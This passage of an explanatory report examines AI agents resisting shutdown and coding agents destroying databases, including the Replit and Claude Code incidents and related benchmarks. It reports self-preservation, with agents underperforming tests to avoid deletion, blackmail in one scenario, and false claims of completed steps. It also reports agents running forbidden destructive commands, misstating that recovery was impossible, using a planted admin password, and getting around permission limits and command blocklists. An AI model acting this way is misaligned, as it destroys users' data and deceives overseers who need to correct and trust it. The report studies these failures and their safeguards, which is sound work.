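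Zhang and colleagues also varied who or what the consequences would affect. Agents taking a short test deliberately answered wrongly in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar comparison to look for models that judge the same upgrade differently depending on whether they are the model being replaced.

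In other scenarios, the agents seemed to protect something other than themselves. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. That deletion is irreversible for the clinic, so some delay may reflect an accurate model of the consequences. Agents also resisted the removal of an ordinary tool more often than their own removal (64% versus 51%).

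The agents' statements did not reliably match their actions. In 35% of the episodes with self-preservation, the agent promised to take the intended step and never took it. In another 9%, it falsely claimed to have taken a step. Some of these failures may come from limited ability, as when an agent ended the conversation too early.

When the agent had to carry out the change itself, 82% of its cases of self-preservation blocked the outcome, compared with less than half when the change was already scheduled and would happen unless the agent intervened. This supports the advice in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* to build shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning.

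### Shutdown as part of a game

A model may also treat a shutdown notice as fiction. In the maths test, that would be partly correct, because the notice concerned a test computer, while the model ran on its developer's servers. Google DeepMind searched Gemini's written reasoning and found that 33% of the episodes in which it didn't comply mentioned the possibility that the shutdown was part of the real challenge. Failures were rarer when Gemini had been told in advance to allow shutdown, but 89% of them mentioned this possibility. One of the investigators compared this to an escape room, where a player takes an announcement that the game will end early as another puzzle.

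Recognizing a test can also make a model behave better. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments on agents facing replacement, which Zhang and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 55.1% of the time when it described the scenario as real, but only 6.5% when it called it a test. A model has reason to get around the shutdown if it sees the scenario as a puzzle, but to comply if it sees a safety test, so a single measure of "test awareness" can't predict whether it will behave better or worse.

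In Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the model interfered with shutdown in 40% of the relevant cases without added guardrails and in 12% with them. But it often recognized that it was in a test, and Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting the results. In the *SURVAIVAL* tests, two of the three models whose reasoning the researchers had saved called almost every episode a test and still showed self-preservation. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation reduced the rate of self-preservation only from 68% to 60%. To reduce test recognition, Biyani and colleagues use real developer sessions, which outside judges found harder to recognize as tests than the benchmark tasks.

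The researchers inferred how models represent shutdown only from their actions, stated reasons and written reasoning, any of which may differ from what the model predicts. They didn't train probes on the models' activations to distinguish a pause from permanent deletion. No one tested systematically whether models expected a shutdown to be temporary, although it usually is for a deployed model, which can start again in a new session.

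As in the previous case on reachability, a model's actions may not reveal its beliefs, so researchers need to measure those beliefs separately. A researcher could give copies of a model the same task and instructions, and vary only whether the session will resume tomorrow, restart without its memory or never run again. Before the shutdown notice arrives, the researcher could use neutral questions and probes to find out what each copy expects to happen to its work and memory. If copies with the same expectations still resisted shutdown at different rates under different objectives, their representation of the ending could not explain the difference.

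## Coding agents that destroyed data

Coding agents are language models that write software and run commands on real computers, where one command can delete years of records. Such agents deleted the production databases (the databases behind live services) of Jason Lemkin in July 2025 and Alexey Grigorev in February 2026. Both have described the incidents in detail, and both got their data back, although Lemkin's agent had written that recovery was impossible.

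### Four classes of software action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by their effect on the world outside the agent. The last column shows what happens if the user changes the request after the agent has acted.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Cost of a changed request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Leaves the world unchanged | Reading a file | None |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete | Usually small |
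| Compensable | No action restores the earlier state, but a follow-up can make the result acceptable | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee | Unavoidable |
| Irreversible | No follow-up exists, or its cost is prohibitive | Deleting the only copy of some data | No plan can fully meet the new request |

Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" only for actions that change nothing. Programmers normally use the word for any action that has the same effect whether it is done once or twice, such as deleting a file.

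They also calculate what share of an agent's tools are idempotent or reversible, and use it to estimate how many steps in a run can't be safely repeated or undone. With three read-only tools and one that sends payments, the share is 75%. But this doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool. An agent with these four tools might read a hundred files and send one payment, or read one file and send a hundred payments.

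Deletion is irreversible only if no backup exists. With a complete and current backup, the same command is reversible. If the backup is from last night, the deletion is compensable, because restoring the backup doesn't recover today's changes. An agent therefore can't classify a deletion from the command alone.

### Lemkin's database

Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app with an agent from Replit, whose service writes software from plain-language requests. The agent had a standing instruction, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". It was also supposed to show every proposed change before making it.

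According to screenshots described in heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent found that the database "appeared empty" and ran the command "npm run db:push" without asking. A script with that name usually changes a database's structure to match the app's code, and the name does not refer to deletion. The records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies were gone. Lemkin later said that the data was real but the app was only a demo.

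The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his 19 July post saying that the rollback had worked. SaaStr explains that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, though The Stack points out that Replit's public guide already said a rollback covers database changes. The agent had described a reversible loss as permanent, and SaaStr writes that this nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the claim.

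Some evidence suggests that the agent misidentified the database it was acting on. Replit used a single database for previews, testing and live use, which Lemkin hadn't realized. An agent that mistook the database for an empty test copy would have had little reason to protect it. Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it* reports that the agent said it had assumed the command would be safe. If so, it also failed to foresee the loss, but the same mistake would explain that, since deleting an empty database destroys no data.

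The agent broke an explicit instruction, but this does not show that it predicted the deletion and went ahead anyway.

Nearly everything known about the agent's reasoning comes from its answers after Lemkin accused it of deleting the database during a freeze. A language model can produce a plausible confession, including a claim that it "panicked", without any record of what led to the command. Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. In one post he suspected that the data had disappeared "between my last session and now", so the data may have been gone before the agent ran the command it later named. It is also unclear what the warnings were about, because SaaStr counts eleven in capital letters against changing code during the freeze, while The Register quotes the same number just after describing a complaint about invented records. A complete log of commands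 and database changes could show what happened, but not what the agent had predicted.

### Grigorev's database

Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers courses in data engineering. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud servers and databases. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a *state file*, and the command "terraform destroy" deletes every resource on that list. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev describes how the list changed during the evening of 26 February.

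| Stage | Resources in the state file | What "terraform destroy" would delete |
|---|---|---|
| Grigorev starts work on a new laptop, with the state file still on the old one | None | Nothing |
| The agent runs Terraform, which builds duplicates until Grigorev stops it | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| The agent unpacks an archive from the old laptop and replaces the state file | The entire live system | The live system |

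At the start, the agent had sensibly advised keeping the new website separate from the course platform, but Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5–10 a month. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled telling the agent not to touch production, to delete only the new resources and to show him a list first. He had also started it in a mode that skips permission requests.

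The agent began by deleting the duplicates individually. When it ran into difficulty, it proposed "terraform destroy", arguing that Terraform had created the resources and removing them that way "would be cleaner and simpler". Grigorev, who hadn't noticed that the agent had replaced the state file, found this logical and let it continue.

The evidence suggests that the agent was mistaken about what the command would delete. Its stated reason fits the second row of the table, where the command would have removed only the duplicates. Recognizing that the command was irreversible wouldn't have helped, because deleting the duplicates was also irreversible and was what Grigorev wanted. The agent had unpacked the archive itself, so it probably had the information it needed. We can't tell from Grigorev's account whether the agent overlooked that information or failed to connect it with the command.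 Nothing in the account suggests that the agent expected to delete the live system.

Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but "terraform destroy" would not have deleted the course platform if the old state file had still been missing.

Grigorev also wrongly expected to be able to restore the database from a backup made at 2 a.m. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the database, had deleted the backups along with it. AWS support found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev writes that AWS restored everything, although a copy from 2 a.m. would lack anything students had submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion.

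### Why the same mistake can be final or harmless

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), who develop a database tool, tested what determines the damage. They first ran 22 typical mistakes as scripts, without an agent, on four database programs. Without backups, most of the mistakes caused permanent data loss, for example 17 of the 21 that applied to PostgreSQL and 18 of 21 on MySQL. With the minimum backup that each program's documentation describes, none did. This is a best case, because the researchers made the backup just before the mistake and nobody added data in between.

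One scripted mistake was reversible in some databases and permanent in others. The script opened a *transaction*, a group of commands that a user can cancel until they confirm it, then deleted a table and cancelled the transaction. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table. MySQL and MariaDB automatically confirm a transaction before deleting a table, so the cancellation did not bring the table back.

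The researchers then ran 9,468 trials in which they gave small language models, most with 4 to 12 billion parameters, ordinary tasks on nine database programs. The tasks included reducing disk usage immediately and cleaning up test data. Some rows were marked as protected, and a trial counted as a loss if any of them were missing or wrongly altered afterwards. The table shows five of the nine programs. Each figure is based on 432 trials, except that one ClickHouse trial was excluded. "Restricted" means the agent had limited permissions, which generally let it delete rows but not whole tables.

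| Database program | Any loss, before undo | Any loss, after undo | Original records lost, after undo | Original records lost, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 14.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 15.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 13.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 15.3% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 13.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% |

The models caused losses about equally often on Cassandra and MySQL, but Cassandra automatically saves a copy before it empties or deletes a table, so every loss there was recoverable. The researchers had cleared MySQL's change log, so its figure for unrecoverable losses may be too high for a server that still has the full log. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for eight minutes by default, so the point of no return comes eight minutes after the command, and an agent or operator who notices the mistake before then can still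 reverse it.

The difference between the second and third columns of figures comes from a backup copy stored next to the original data. Across all nine programs, the agent destroyed only this copy in 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss. In most of these, the agent took literally an instruction to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the list omitted the copy.

Some losses on Valkey resemble Grigorev's. In 23 of the 57 Valkey trials that lost data, the model tried to empty the test data but emptied the live data, because every session started in the live database. This happened even though the instructions stated which database was which.

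The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database. Without restrictions, permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across the four main models. The largest model in the study, with 35 billion parameters, caused no fewer losses than two much smaller ones, but this comparison used only one run of each task. Kaya and colleagues tested no frontier models, so these loss rates probably don't apply to the strongest current agents, although how each database handles a deletion doesn't depend on the model.

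The agents did not reliably report the damage. At least 20% of the 739 trials with damage ended without a usable account of it, mostly because the agent ran out of turns. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, the agents missed or denied the damage.

### Damage after recognizing the evidence

SABER, a 2026 benchmark that Kaya and colleagues cite, scores coding agents on the state they leave a project in. Every model tested had a harmful-action rate above 54%, and the rate differed little between models with 9 billion and 397 billion parameters. Safety benchmarks contain more hazards than everyday work does, so these rates don't estimate how often agents do damage in normal use.

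CAVE-Bench, from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing whether agents act against what they know. In each of its 365 tasks, an agent's work is correct and someone then falsely blames it for a problem. The project files contain evidence for the work, but the facts that would refute the accusation are in a system the agent can't reach. The agent should leave the work alone and ask for the missing facts.

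In one task, an infrastructure leader blames a website's security certificate setting for an error. An agent found that no replacement certificate was available and recognized that removing the setting would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. The researchers measure harm by replaying later events. In this task, the events are 60 attempts to connect, which all succeed with the setting and all fail without it.

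Across 14 models, false accusations led to damage in up to 60.06% of runs. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and act on it. Stronger models often cited the evidence supporting the existing work and still did damage, which resembles the belief-action gap. A language model graded whether an agent had recognized the evidence, and it agreed with experts in 88.3% of the runs they checked.

This is better evidence that an agent can foresee harm and go ahead than anything in Lemkin's screenshots, because the agent recognized the harm before it acted. It doesn't show that agents foresee *permanent* harm, since an operator could probably restore the certificate setting, although the outage would already have happened. The readiness to accept blame is also a reason to distrust the Replit agent's confession.

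### Better judgement

An agent with better judgement would check its target, look for a backup and ask the user before deleting anything it was unsure about. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that current benchmarks discourage this. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that checked, while an agent that stops to ask may run out of steps and score nothing. Developers would therefore have to change how they train and evaluate agents, and users would have to accept slower work and more questions.

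An agent's good judgement also helps only if the user accepts it. Claude Code advised Grigorev to keep the two projects separate, which would have prevented the loss, but he rejected the advice. An agent more cautious about irreversible commands might have asked for approval before running "terraform destroy", but Grigorev has said that he agreed with the idea at the time. A list of the resources to be deleted would have been more useful than a request for approval, because it would have included the course database.

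Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose enforcing such pauses from outside the model. Their system blocks the next action if required information is missing, if the agent can't confirm the current state, or if nobody has approved a high-impact step. It then asks a question, runs one limited check or hands over to a person. In tests on 144 scenarios with seven model families, it blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions and achieved 75–92% usability on authorized tasks.

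Mao and colleagues tried both approaches. A short rule about evidence reduced false confessions, and a gate in the software around the agent cut measured harm by 74%. The gate relied on live signals from the benchmark, so a company would have to supply its own.

### Surroundings that limit or undo the damage

An independent backup works whether the agent misjudged the step, chose the wrong target or ignored a warning, but it has to be out of the agent's reach. Kaya and colleagues describe a third incident, in April 2026, in which an agent deleted a company's database together with the backups on the same storage volume. The provider restored the data from its own backups.

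Grigorev now keeps backups that neither Terraform nor the database controls. Every night, a program restores the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and checks that the result is readable. This requires storage and some engineering work. Separate cloud accounts for testing and live use would have kept an agent in the test account away from live data, but he decided they were too much overhead for one person. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, so he loses some of the time they used to save him.

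Limited permissions interfere less with legitimate work, but they protect only against the commands they withhold. In the database study, they lowered success on simple legitimate tasks by at most nine percentage points, and they also prevented requested changes to a table's structure. On Valkey, they eliminated the loss of original records by withholding the commands that empty a database. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, they made almost no difference because agents could still delete rows. In 14 of 72 paired trials of the disk-space task on those two programs, an agent that was refused permission to empty or delete a table deleted rows from it instead. Agents came across an administrator's password that the researchers had planted in 106 trials and used it in 24, mostly to make a requested change.

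A list of forbidden commands has a similar weakness. Grigorev recalls reading about an agent that was blocked from running a deletion command and wrote a short program to do the same thing. Unlike a robot's safety filter, such a list checks the wording of a command and not the state it leads to, so it treats a "terraform destroy" that removes duplicates the same as one that removes a live system.

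After Lemkin's loss, Replit began giving each app separate databases for development and live use. According to its current documentation, the agent can't modify the live one. But when a user publishes an app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the live one, including deleted tables and columns. So if the agent deletes a table in development, the user could unknowingly delete the live copy, and the data in it, by publishing.

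None of these arrangements can undo a sent email or a settled payment. The only protection for such actions is to check them beforehand, which causes delays and needless interruptions.
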